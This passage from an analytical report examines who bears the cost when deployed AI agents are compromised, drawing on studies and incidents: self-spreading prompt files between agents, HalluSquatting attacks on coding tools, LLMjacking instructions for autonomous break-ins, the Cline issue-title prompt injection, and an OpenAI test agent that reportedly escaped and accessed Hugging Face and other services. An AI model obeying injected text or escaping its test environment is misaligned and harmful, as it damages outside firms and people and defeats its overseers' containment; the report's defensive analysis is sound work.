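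The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that adding a short warning about self-spreading text to an agent's standing instructions cut transmission to near zero. The researchers then spent 15 rounds trying to evolve a text that would overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of more than 150 candidates spread beyond one hop. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to clean up the partner's own file. A firm that adds the warning therefore protects its partners as well as itself. Because adding it takes almost no effort, a firm that knows about the warning should want it for its own protection, and firms that go without it probably do so mainly because they don't know about it.

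Spreading was harder in more realistic settings. In a second experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. Texts that spread when the infected agent could message all the others mostly failed when it could message only one, which would have had to pass them on. On a mock social network, Papadopoulos and colleagues couldn't breed a text that spread by persuasion alone, though one that also used ordinary malware had moderate success with one model. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread such texts but no successes.

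None of these tests measures the infection rate between business partners' agents. Those agents usually have work to do, and in the experiments, having a task made agents fail to pass the text on. But they also have more reason to trust each other than strangers on a social network do, and agents that distrusted the sender were harder to infect.

### Total effort, the weakest link and the best defender

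Two firms' agents can depend on the same tool, data store or supplier even if they never exchange a message. How much each firm should spend on security then depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Varian analysed three ways such efforts can combine in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's work. Suppose four retailers help to maintain an open-source tool that connects their agents to a payment service, and a breach of the tool would cost each of them $400,000. If spending reduces the risk as it did for the single retailer earlier, the four firms will spend $50,000 in total, the same as one firm would spend alone. The best total for the group is $150,000. Each new user of the tool raises the best total but leaves actual spending unchanged.

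If one firm has more at stake than the others, it pays for everything. A retailer with $900,000 to lose would spend $100,000, and the other three would spend nothing, because the tool would already be safer than they would have paid to make it. A milder version of this effect can occur when firms are more loosely connected. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a network model in which each firm reduces its own effort by a fraction of each neighbour's, so one firm's improvement discourages others, which is the opposite of tipping.

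In the weakest-link case, every firm's security depends on the firm that makes the least effort, so no firm gains by being more careful than that one. A data store that several firms' agents can write to roughly fits this case, because an attacker who controls any one of those agents can leave malicious text for the others to read.

Identical firms can still spend the right amount on security. Four retailers with $400,000 each at stake would each spend $50,000, which is also best for the group, although they could settle on a lower amount if each expected the others to spend less. If one had only $225,000 at stake, it would spend $25,000 and the other three would cut their spending to match, even though about $44,000 each would be best for the group. Varian shows that when costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that finds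 security very expensive.

In the best-shot case, security depends only on the greatest effort any firm makes, as when a city has several walls and the highest one determines whether it falls. A thorough review of the shared tool, with published fixes, protects every firm that uses it, and a second review adds much less. The firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does the review, but it does too little because it ignores what the others would lose.

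Companies that share a supplier can depend on both the supplier's security and one another's. The supplier's own hardening protects all its customers, but if it trusts requests from every customer's agent, the least careful customer may let an attacker in. Requiring customers to harden their agents would reduce that risk but would do little about flaws in the supplier's own systems.

### Protection that sends attackers elsewhere

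One firm's protection can also harm others by diverting attackers to them. Kunreuther and Heal illustrate this with burglar alarms. Suppose a street has ten identical houses and one burglar, who will rob one house without an alarm. The robbery would cost the owner 1,000, and an alarm with a visible sign costs 300. At first, each owner expects to lose 100, so nobody buys an alarm.

Now suppose an insurer requires seven owners to install an alarm. The other three each face a one-in-three chance of a robbery, or an expected loss of 333, so they buy alarms too. This tipping makes everyone worse off, because the street has spent 3,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000. If the burglar moves to the next street, the alarms have not prevented any loss.

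Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a concealed device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, so it protected all the cars in an area. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was up to 15 times its cost, but buyers received less than a tenth of that benefit.

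An agent that visibly resists an attacker's first attempts may lead the attacker to try a competitor instead. This happens only if the attacker has to choose between targets. Someone who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes can try them all, so one firm's resistance doesn't raise the risk for the rest. Logs that help investigators identify the attacker, or that let the firm warn others, can protect other firms too, much as LoJack's hidden trackers help deter thefts of cars that don't have them.

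Nagaraj and Lee study diversion inside a single organisation. In their Theorem 5.18, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the defender can monitor and one that it can't. The share of effort on the unmonitored route is:

1 / [1 + (a/b)^(1/(1 − α))]

The attacker's return is a on the monitored route and b on the other, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns to extra effort diminish on either route. Spending on detection lowers a, so the attacker shifts effort to the unmonitored route. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, that route's share of effort rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units. They conclude that detection "feeds the tail" of rare and catastrophic losses.

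Going by Nagaraj and Lee's own numbers, total harm also falls, from about 1.08 to 0.40. Detection still makes things worse if harm through the unmonitored route is much more serious, and they do assume it is irreversible. The theorem assumes that attackers' total effort is fixed, so the effect would be weaker if some gave up when monitoring improved. It also doesn't show that attackers move from one firm to another. For the retailer, the result is mainly a reason to limit the refund tool itself before paying for more alerts.

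### Many deployers failing together

Firms that share a model, framework or default setting can suffer the same breach even if none of them infects another. This is called a correlated failure. The best-known warning about this risk is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Dan Geer and six other security specialists. It argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which one flaw could disable most of the world's computers, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop.

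Suppose 100 deployers each have a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, so five are breached on average. If the risks are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the risk comes from a flaw in a model they share, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 fail at once. A single deployer's expected loss is the same either way, so it has little reason to care. The added harm from simultaneous failures falls on customers who can't switch to a working competitor and on whoever has to handle 100 breaches at once.

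Shared systems may also attract attackers. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the payoff from attacking a shared system grows with the number of firms that depend on it, while the cost of the attack stays the same. In their example, an attacker who mainly wants money prefers the shared system once 36 firms use it, and one who wants disruption prefers it once five do. Each firm that joins makes the system a slightly better target, and part of the added risk falls on the existing users.

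Using several AI monitors doesn't solve the problem if they share a model. Nagaraj and Lee show that if the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them together still have 37% of the error variance of one, and adding more cannot bring it below 30%.

Models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection, as Anthropic's test results showed, so a firm that picks an unusual model only for variety could easily raise its own risk. Better hardening by the provider of a popular model protects all its customers and, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, also makes the shared system less attractive to attack.

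Different models may also make the same mistakes. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called HalluSquatting. A user asks an agent to download a popular software project by name, and the model guesses the rest of the address. If an attacker can predict which wrong address the model will guess, they can register it beforehand and leave instructions there for the agent.

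The researchers first asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the addresses of 15 projects, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about ten recent projects, but in only 0.9% of answers about five old ones. For two of the recent projects, all six models gave the same wrong address. Most errors were less useful to an attacker, since only 18 of the 1,616 distinct addresses were both free to register and given by at least two models. Still, for every recent project, at least one of the ten most likely guesses was free to register.

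The researchers then registered their own addresses and tested the full attack on nine popular tools. An attack succeeded if the tool fetched the planted material and carried out the instructions in it.

| Tool | Trials per test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 20 | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | 20 | 35% |
| Cline | 20 | 45% |
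| OpenClaw | 10 | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 | 100% |

These rates are imprecise, since a result of 25% in 20 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 47%. The tests of the first six tools, all coding assistants, used a single project whose address most of the models tended to get wrong in the same way, so the average project would probably give lower rates. The researchers notified the vendors before publishing, and later versions may behave differently. The experiment does show that one planted address can catch users of several tools and models, even if those users have no connection with each other.

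Web search prevented most of the errors. In 1,381 usable runs of Cursor CLI, the agent found the right address 93.4% of the time when it searched first and 0.9% of the time when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. Searching didn't always help, particularly when two projects shared a name. But a toolmaker could prevent most of these errors for all its customers by requiring a search before every download.

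## How have compromised agents harmed people outside the firm that ran them?

The researchers ran the HalluSquatting tests themselves, so no outsider lost anything. In real breaches of AI tools, outsiders have lost data, money and working time. In two of the best-documented, at Salesloft and Vercel, the attackers used stolen access tokens and did not need to fool a language model.

### One stolen token at Salesloft

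Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to handle sales enquiries. Its maker, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to their Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep records of their clients, sales and support requests. In August 2025 a thief used Drift's access tokens to copy those records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. Larsen, a Google analyst, said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*.

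Salesloft was in the best position to prevent this. Another of the Google analysts told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thief access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Customers could not see how Salesloft guarded those tokens, but they could have limited the damage by keeping passwords out of their Salesforce records. Passwords can end up there when someone pastes one into a support request. Salesforce and Google both said the core Salesforce platform had no flaw.

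Each customer had deliberately told Salesforce to accept Drift's requests, and the thief abused that permission. The thief then searched the stolen records for credentials to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data-storage company Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues thought that collecting these credentials was the main purpose of the attack, which would make the 700 organisations a route to further victims. As of late August, Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, had not seen anyone use the credentials.

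Nobody knew the full extent at first. Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected, and Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On August 28 the Google team reported that the thief had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as potentially compromised.

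Drift's customers were the deployers, and they bore much of the loss from a failure at their vendor. The harm then reached the people in the deployers' records, who might have written to a support desk without ever hearing of Drift.

Salesloft had to pay for its own investigation, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store until further notice. Each affected customer had to check its logs, search its records for secrets and replace any it found. If this took each of 700 organisations 40 hours, they would have spent 28,000 hours in total, about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Salesloft had a financial reason to care about those hours only to the extent that customers might leave or sue.

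### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its customers store environment variables there, which are settings that can include database passwords and keys to outside services. In April 2026, Vercel (2026) disclosed that an intruder had read some of these variables. The attack began at Context.ai, a small company that sells an AI office suite.

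The intruder used a token stolen from Context.ai to get into a Vercel employee's Google work account, and from there into the employee's Vercel account. The intruder then moved through Vercel's internal systems to the customers' variables.

Several parties could have prevented this breach. Context.ai could have protected the tokens better. The security firm Hudson Rock suspects that the breach began in February, when a Context.ai employee picked up password-stealing malware while downloading cheats for the game Roblox, but Context.ai had not confirmed this. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes a statement in which Context.ai said that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. Context.ai had an obvious interest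 in sharing the blame, but if its statement is right, stricter settings at Vercel would have stopped the employee from granting such broad permissions.

Vercel encrypted all the variables, but it also chose to let its systems decrypt any that the customer had not marked "sensitive". Customers could have protected their secrets if they knew about this option and remembered to use it.

At each step, one system relied on an identity that another had already accepted. Google accepted Context.ai's token, Vercel accepted the employee's Google account, and Vercel's internal systems accepted the employee. An outsider with the token could therefore pass every later check.

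Vercel said the breach affected a limited subset of its customers, and a wider search later found a small number of additional accounts. These customers had no way of knowing that a Vercel employee had connected Context.ai. The stolen keys could open systems outside Vercel, so deleting a Vercel project didn't remove the danger. Someone also offered the stolen data for sale under the name ShinyHunters, a criminal group that denied involvement.

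Vercel found signs of compromise in other customer accounts, but it believes these were unrelated to this attack. A company can struggle to tell which of its customers' losses it caused, even with full access to its own logs.

Vercel paid for investigators and repairs, and it closed the incident on October 16, about six months after disclosing it. Its customers had to spend their own time replacing keys and checking for misuse.

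On April 20, the day after it named the source of the attack, Vercel recorded product changes that included "stronger defaults" for environment variables. It doesn't describe the new setting. Under the old default, a customer who did nothing got the weaker protection.

Vercel made the change quickly, which suggests that it could have done so earlier at a modest cost. A company that bears little of its customers' losses might well leave such a default alone. But Vercel may have overlooked the risk, or worried that a stricter setting would disrupt customers' existing projects, so the timing doesn't prove that it knowingly left others to bear the losses.

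### Computing at someone else's expense

Attackers can also use someone else's AI model without permission, which security researchers call LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model). In October 2026, the security company Symantec described a tool that looks for AI systems open to anyone on the internet and uses them to plan break-ins elsewhere.

Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that Symantec observed this tool through a decoy set up to look like an unprotected AI service, and did not see it take over a real company's system. That summer, the tool's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, apparently believing that a working model would carry them out. The instructions told the model to look for targets, steal databases and credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining software, and continue for up to 100,000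 steps without asking a person for approval.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy never ran the attackers' tools. Symantec therefore has good evidence of what the operators wanted to do, and that they tried it on at least one target. Neither Markovic nor Poireault says how many systems were hijacked or how many victims followed. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests in total, from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were scans, attempts to use stolen keys, and searches for exposed files.

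Other security teams have seen related attacks. On June 12, Sysdig (2026) observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Microsoft (2026) reported three compromises of AI systems. In one, intruders broke into LiteLLM, software that passes a company's requests to model providers, then collected secrets and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

The owner of an exposed system could usually prevent its misuse by requiring a login or taking it off the public internet, but many owners do neither. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computers. An attacker can use an open system without impersonating anyone. If the system forwards requests to a commercial provider, the provider accepts the attacker's requests as those of a paying customer and has no account of the attacker's to ban.

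The owner pays for the computing, so it has good reason to close the system once it notices the bill. The outsiders are the people the attacker goes on to rob, and it would be hard to say how much of their loss any one owner caused. Poireault notes that the hijacked model plans the break-ins, while the attack tool's components carry them out. Because so many systems are exposed, an attacker who lost access to one could move to the next. A single owner who added a login would therefore save money but protect outsiders very little. If nearly every owner added one, attackers would have to pay for their own models or find another way to steal access.

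An October 2026 breach at OpenCode, an open-source AI coding agent, shows how a firm's users can be billed for computing that attackers steal. Attackers broke into an older system and affected 1.4% of the users of its online Console, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). OpenCode ran the system and was best placed to protect it. Some users had stored keys there for buying AI services from other companies, and those companies treated anyone with a key as the customer.

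Users bore the charges at first. Some reported losing hundreds of dollars and a few more than $1,000, according to a Ukrainian news report by Syzov (2026), *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*. OpenCode then said it was refunding unauthorised charges, and OpenAI said it was working with OpenCode to reimburse its own customers for the credits the attackers had used. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought the attackers had.

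These refunds moved at least part of the users' loss back to companies that could do something about it. An unauthorised charge is fairly easy to refund because the bill shows the amount and who owes it. The hours that Drift's customers spent replacing passwords, and the harm to a stranger whose support request was stolen, are harder to compensate because they don't appear on any bill.

### Models that escaped their tests

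Misconfigured tests at AI laboratories also let models enter real companies' systems in 2026, without any attacker taking control of them. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that an OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also accessed four other public services. Such incidents are containment failures, because the laboratory designs the test and can isolate it. The affected companies have no say in the laboratory's precautions, yet they have to find out what the model reached and whether it changed anything, as they would after a criminal attack.

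### The Instagram support agent

In spring 2026, attackers used an AI support tool run by Meta to take over Instagram accounts. The tool helped people who couldn't log in and could send them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the system failed to check whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account. Someone could ask for help with another person's account, receive the link and set a new password.

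Meta could have prevented this by comparing the two addresses before sending the link. Account holders could have protected themselves with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but they had no reason to expect that Meta's support tool would help a stranger. The attackers exploited Instagram's account system, which trusted requests from that tool.

The account holders bore the loss. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to April 17. Meta discovered it on May 31, 44 days later. The total is probably an upper bound. Meta says its Nebraska figure is one, because some people who reset a password may have been the real owners. An intruder could have read private messages and seen contact details and dates of birth. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hackers briefly put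 pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Hijackers reportedly sold many high-profile accounts, according to SecurityWeek.

Meta turned off the tool on the day it discovered the attack, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove their identity before logging in again. It paid for that work but, according to the Maine filing, did not offer identity-theft protection to the people whose details the intruders had seen, so they would have to buy any such service themselves.

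The attackers made their requests openly, so this was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. If so, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would also have sent the link. It was still a clear case of a confused deputy. David C's rule that an agent's privileges should match those of the party whose text it reads would have prevented it, however persuasive the attackers were.

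### A prompt injection that reached other people's computers

The clearest reported case of prompt injection affecting outsiders is Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025 its developers assigned an agent to sort problem reports, which anyone can file. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), found that an attacker could take control of the agent through the text of a report, then work through Cline's development system to reach the credentials for publishing its software.

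Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1 and sent several more messages, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline also tried to revoke the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token, which left one still working. When Khan passed on a claim that someone held valid credentials, Cline assured him that it had revoked them all. On February 17, somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

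Developers installed the compromised Cline release because it came from Cline's usual source. It added OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, to their computers without asking. Developers downloaded the release about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that users' data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The direct harm was therefore fairly small, although an unwanted agent with full access to a developer's computer is serious. Cline had to repair its publishing system, and the people who had installed the release had to check their machines and remove OpenClaw.

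The attacker probably got in through the prompt injection, but this hasn't been proven. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's publishing process between January 31 and February 3, but couldn't establish that the intruder had entered through the agent. The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more firmly that the attacker found Khan's test code before he published his findings and used the same flaw. The AI Incident Database qualifies its account with "reportedly".

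Cline's slow response is better evidence of possible underinvestment than the breach alone. Cline left the flaw open for 39 days after Khan's first report, then removed the agent within a day of his going public, so the most important repair was evidently quick. Khan believed an attacker could have used the flaw to send malicious updates to millions of developers, so the repair could have prevented much more harm than actually occurred. Cline later admitted that its response time was unacceptable. Its managers may have weighed the risk and ignored it, or nobody may have read Khan's messages. Charging Cline for its users' losses would give it a reason to fix either problem, but only if managers ignored the risk did Cline deliberately leave it to others.

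### How much is specific to agents?

One can separate the effect of agents from ordinary software risk by asking whether each attack would still have worked if a conventional program with the same access had replaced the AI.

| Case | Way in | Would it have worked against a conventional program? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Stolen token | Yes |
| Vercel | Stolen token | Yes |
| OpenCode | Break-in to an older system | Yes |
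| Exposed models | Often no login required | For mining cryptocurrency, yes; for planning attacks, no |
| Instagram | Request to the support tool | Yes, on Meta's account |
| Cline | Probably text in a problem report | Probably not by this route |

In most of these attacks, a company suffered because a supplier with access to its systems was insecure, which is a familiar supply-chain risk. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told CyberScoop that stolen tokens and connections between cloud services had long been a blind spot for businesses. Criminals can also steal computing power without an AI system. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a cloud server that the security firm Darktrace caught mining cryptocurrency. Its owner had left a remote-login service open to the whole internet, which was a plausible way in, though Darktrace couldn't confirm that the attackers used it.

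Counts of AI incidents can blur the distinction between manipulating a model and stealing from an AI company. The OECD's automated incident monitor classes the Vercel breach as an AI incident because the attacker got in through Context.ai's product, according to the machine-written explanation in *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks*. By that standard, a stolen token counts if it came from an AI company but not if it came from the maker of an ordinary calendar program. A total built this way would be a poor measure of how often attackers manipulate models.

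The comparison with a conventional program also has a weakness, because it assumes that both have the same access. An agent that works across someone's email, documents and calendar needs broad permissions to be useful, and a person trying it out may well click "Allow All". A program that only schedules meetings would have less reason to request such broad permissions. If companies give agents more access than they gave older software, an ordinary token theft will do more damage even when the model works perfectly. This may have happened at Vercel. It is a weaker explanation for Drift, since a conventional chat program for sales enquiries would probably have needed much the same records.

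Agents can also give more people a way to attack. Khan points out that every technique in the Cline attack was already well known. Before Cline added the agent, an outsider trying to reach its publishing system would have needed a difficult route, such as getting harmful code into the project or taking over a developer's account. Afterwards, anyone with a free account could try by filing a problem report. The retailer's public inbox creates a similar opening.

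No confirmed case of prompt injection appears to have harmed outsiders on the scale of the Drift thefts. The Cline case comes closest, with thousands of downloads but little known damage. Researchers have shown many times that such attacks can work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams of researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, all as demonstrations.

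Attackers may have found stolen tokens easier to use, since a token works every time and a malicious email may not. Some prompt injections may also have gone unnoticed, because the agent's records would look legitimate. A company that finds a strange refund might attribute it to a model error. The lack of a large confirmed case is some evidence that the harm has so far been limited, but weaker evidence than it would be if victims could easily recognise the attack.

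This distinction affects the choice of what to fix. A model immune to prompt injection would have made no difference to the thefts at Drift or Vercel. Tokens that gave access to fewer systems and expired sooner could have reduced the damage in both cases. At Cline, the token used for the unauthorised release would not have worked if it had expired before February 17.

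## How much do deployers underinvest, and can the outside cost be measured?

A list of known breaches includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how many deployers secure their agents badly or how much more they should spend. Those questions require different kinds of evidence, and people often treat evidence of weak security practice as proof of underinvestment or an externality.

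| Claim | What it would mean for the retailer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak practice | The support agent can read every order | Checks of real settings at a random sample of deployers |
| Underinvestment | Limiting lookups would cost $20,000 and save everyone together $60,000 | The price of the measure, how far it lowers the risk, and everyone's losses |
| Externality | Customers would otherwise bear $50,000 of that $60,000 | A record of who lost what and who got it back |

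Weak security practice, underinvestment and externalities can each occur without the others. An agent with far too much access to a public product catalogue is badly set up, but fixing it would prevent almost no loss. A deployer can also underinvest because it misjudges the risk, even when there is no externality. Most of the published figures concern weak practice.

### What the surveys asked

The most quoted survey is *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The Alliance ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

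In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents "often receive more access than necessary", most of them only somewhat. Respondents could have agreed because of what they had heard about other companies, so this doesn't show that 74% of organisations give agents more privileges than necessary, as Choi reports. Choi also cites the survey as finding that only 22% of organisations apply access rules consistently. That is the share who said their organisation applied its rules "very consistently" to agents. Another 32% chose "mostly consistently", so just over half reported fairly consistent practice.

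Baron's questions about specific practices are better evidence. Only 18% of respondents said an agent's access typically depended on its own permissions, while 23% said it depended on those of the person making the request. Asked how often they replaced their agents' credentials, 20% said continuously or at each use, 9% said rarely or never, and 33% didn't know. An organisation in the last two groups could easily have old tokens in use, like the one that let somebody publish the unauthorised Cline release.

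These answers are self-reported, and 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents. A random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six points, but the Alliance doesn't describe its sample as random, so the real error could be larger.

A different question can produce nearly the opposite impression. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports on research by the security vendor Cequence and the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates. In that research, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, although only a third of agents had least-privilege access. The surveys had different respondents, but people may also think agents in general have too much access while making an exception for their own.

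The Cloud Security Alliance has run similar surveys with other vendors. In one commissioned by Zenity, which sells an AI governance platform, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Another, published with Token Security, which sells software for detecting unknown agents, found such agents at 82% of enterprises. The answers may be accurate, but each vendor sells a remedy for the problem its survey measured, so it has little reason to pay for a survey on whether the remedy would cost more than the harm. A test of underinvestment would require that comparison.

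### What breached companies lacked

Another popular figure, from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, is that 97% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach of any kind. About 13% of these organisations reported an AI incident, so the 97% is a share of roughly 78 organisations.

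The figure was 92% in the next edition, which IBM summarises in *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Of the 602 organisations in that study, 21% had suffered an AI-related breach, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). The fall from 97% to 92% is weak evidence of progress, because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year and doesn't choose them at random.

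A high percentage among victims also means little without a comparison to other companies. If 92% of all companies lacked access controls, having them might make no difference. Emerging Europe reports that 40% of all organisations in the 2026 study applied access controls to their AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had an AI breach (4%), compared with 116 of the 361 without them (32%).

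The effect of access controls could be much smaller than this suggests. People whose AI system had just been breached may have called their controls improper because of the breach. Organisations with controls may also be more careful in other ways, or use AI less. Since every organisation in the study had suffered some breach, the two rates don't apply to companies in general. IBM thinks its 2025 sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

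The 2026 study also offers a clue about why companies spend too little on security, if they do. IBM says that 85% of breached organisations plan to spend more in response to threats from the most advanced AI models. Emerging Europe points out that this figure covers only the 356 organisations that answered a follow-up in May and had heard of those threats. About 303 organisations, half of the original sample, therefore plan to spend more for this reason. In the original interviews, 64% of the full sample had planned an increase. Organisations may not carry out these plans. A firm that spends more after learning of a danger to itself may have misjudged its own risk. But the danger may also have grown, in which case the old budget was right when the firm set it.

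### Counting exposed OpenClaw agents

Researchers can scan the internet to learn some of the settings deployers use without asking them. The best-measured case is OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the compromised Cline release put on developers' computers. It runs on its owner's machine or a rented server and can connect to email, chat and files. The owner operates it through a web control panel. If the owner leaves this panel reachable from the internet, anyone who gets past its login can use whatever the agent has access to.

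Several security companies counted these panels in early 2026, when the agent was spreading quickly and its creator renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then OpenClaw. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on January 31, and Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reports about 17,500 a few days later. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, from Bitsight, reports more than 30,000. SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* explains how the company reached that count.

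| Count | Date in 2026 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 (Censys) | January 31 | Pages with either of two panel titles |
| About 17,500 (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*) | Published February 3 | Pages with any of three panel titles |
| Over 30,000 (Cruz) | January 27 to February 8 | Every instance seen on any day, on the default port only |
| 24,034 (SecurityScorecard, first search) | Before February 9 | Pages found by title |
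| 40,214 (SecurityScorecard, final figure) | By February 9 | Instances found by the page's icon |

SecurityScorecard's total rose by two-thirds, partly because more people were installing the agent and partly because the company began searching for the icon instead of the title. The 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, and only 23,505 of them displayed an active control panel. Cruz's total covers 13 days, so it includes servers that their owners switched off after a few hours. It also covers only the default port, the numbered channel the panel normally uses. Hunt.io found fewer than half of its instances on that port. Censys didn't search for the newest title, "OpenClaw Control", which had appeared the day before.

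The three counts by title agree fairly well, ranging from 17,500 to 24,000, which is probably the best estimate of how many panels a stranger could find at one time in early February. The scans can't detect agents that their owners set up safely, so they don't show what share of OpenClaw users left theirs exposed.

A stranger who finds a panel can't necessarily use it. Censys noted that most of the instances it found still required a token. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable, and said attackers could take over the host machine in 12,812 cases. Those cases are 32% of the instances it counted, or 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must include less serious flaws or use a different total.

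Hunt.io described all 17,500 instances it found as vulnerable to one serious flaw, but it identified them by title, which doesn't show whether an owner had installed the January 29 fix. Hunt.io also wrote that anyone who could reach the panel could download the owner's stored keys. But according to Techzine, an owner had to click a malicious link, and the attack then worked even on an agent that wasn't open to the internet. If Techzine is right, the number of exposed panels is a poor measure of how many people this flaw put at risk.

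### Whether OpenClaw was public by default

SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default settings. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) repeats SecurityScorecard's claim that the panel accepts connections from any network unless the owner restricts it. But Censys wrote that, by default, the panel accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

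OpenClaw's default network access depends on how the owner installs it. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine. Inside a container, a sealed package in which servers often run software, it listens on all networks unless the owner chooses otherwise. According to OpenClaw's *Networking and storage*, the setup script for Docker, a popular container system, selects a setting called "lan", which has the same effect.

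This default was older than the scans. A line dated January 2 in the documentation of Clawdbot (2026), as the agent was then called, gave "lan" as the default for containers. But the same container's own start command listened only locally, according to OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*. SecurityScorecard's claim was wrong for ordinary installations and right for people who used the Docker script. Even with the script, a stranger could reach the panel only if the server's network and firewall allowed it.

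Cruz thinks many owners exposed the panel on purpose, because they wanted to use their assistant from anywhere. The software blocked ordinary connections from other machines, so some owners installed a relay that made every visitor look local, and others turned on an option meant only for trusted networks. The software then required a password or token, but accepted the single letter "a".

OpenClaw has since closed some of these gaps. Earlier versions let owners run the panel without a login, and the first release under the new name removed that option. The panel now rejects blank passwords, and its security check warns about short ones. The panel also refuses visitors who arrive through a relay on the same machine, unless the owner has registered the relay.

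The exposed panels are good evidence of weak practice and, because the fix was easy, fairly good evidence of underinvestment. Owners could keep the local setting or connect through a private network. Their own email and passwords were at stake, so most would probably have done this if they had understood the danger, which suggests a mistake more than an externality. The installer warned them, but Cruz believes many clicked through without reading.

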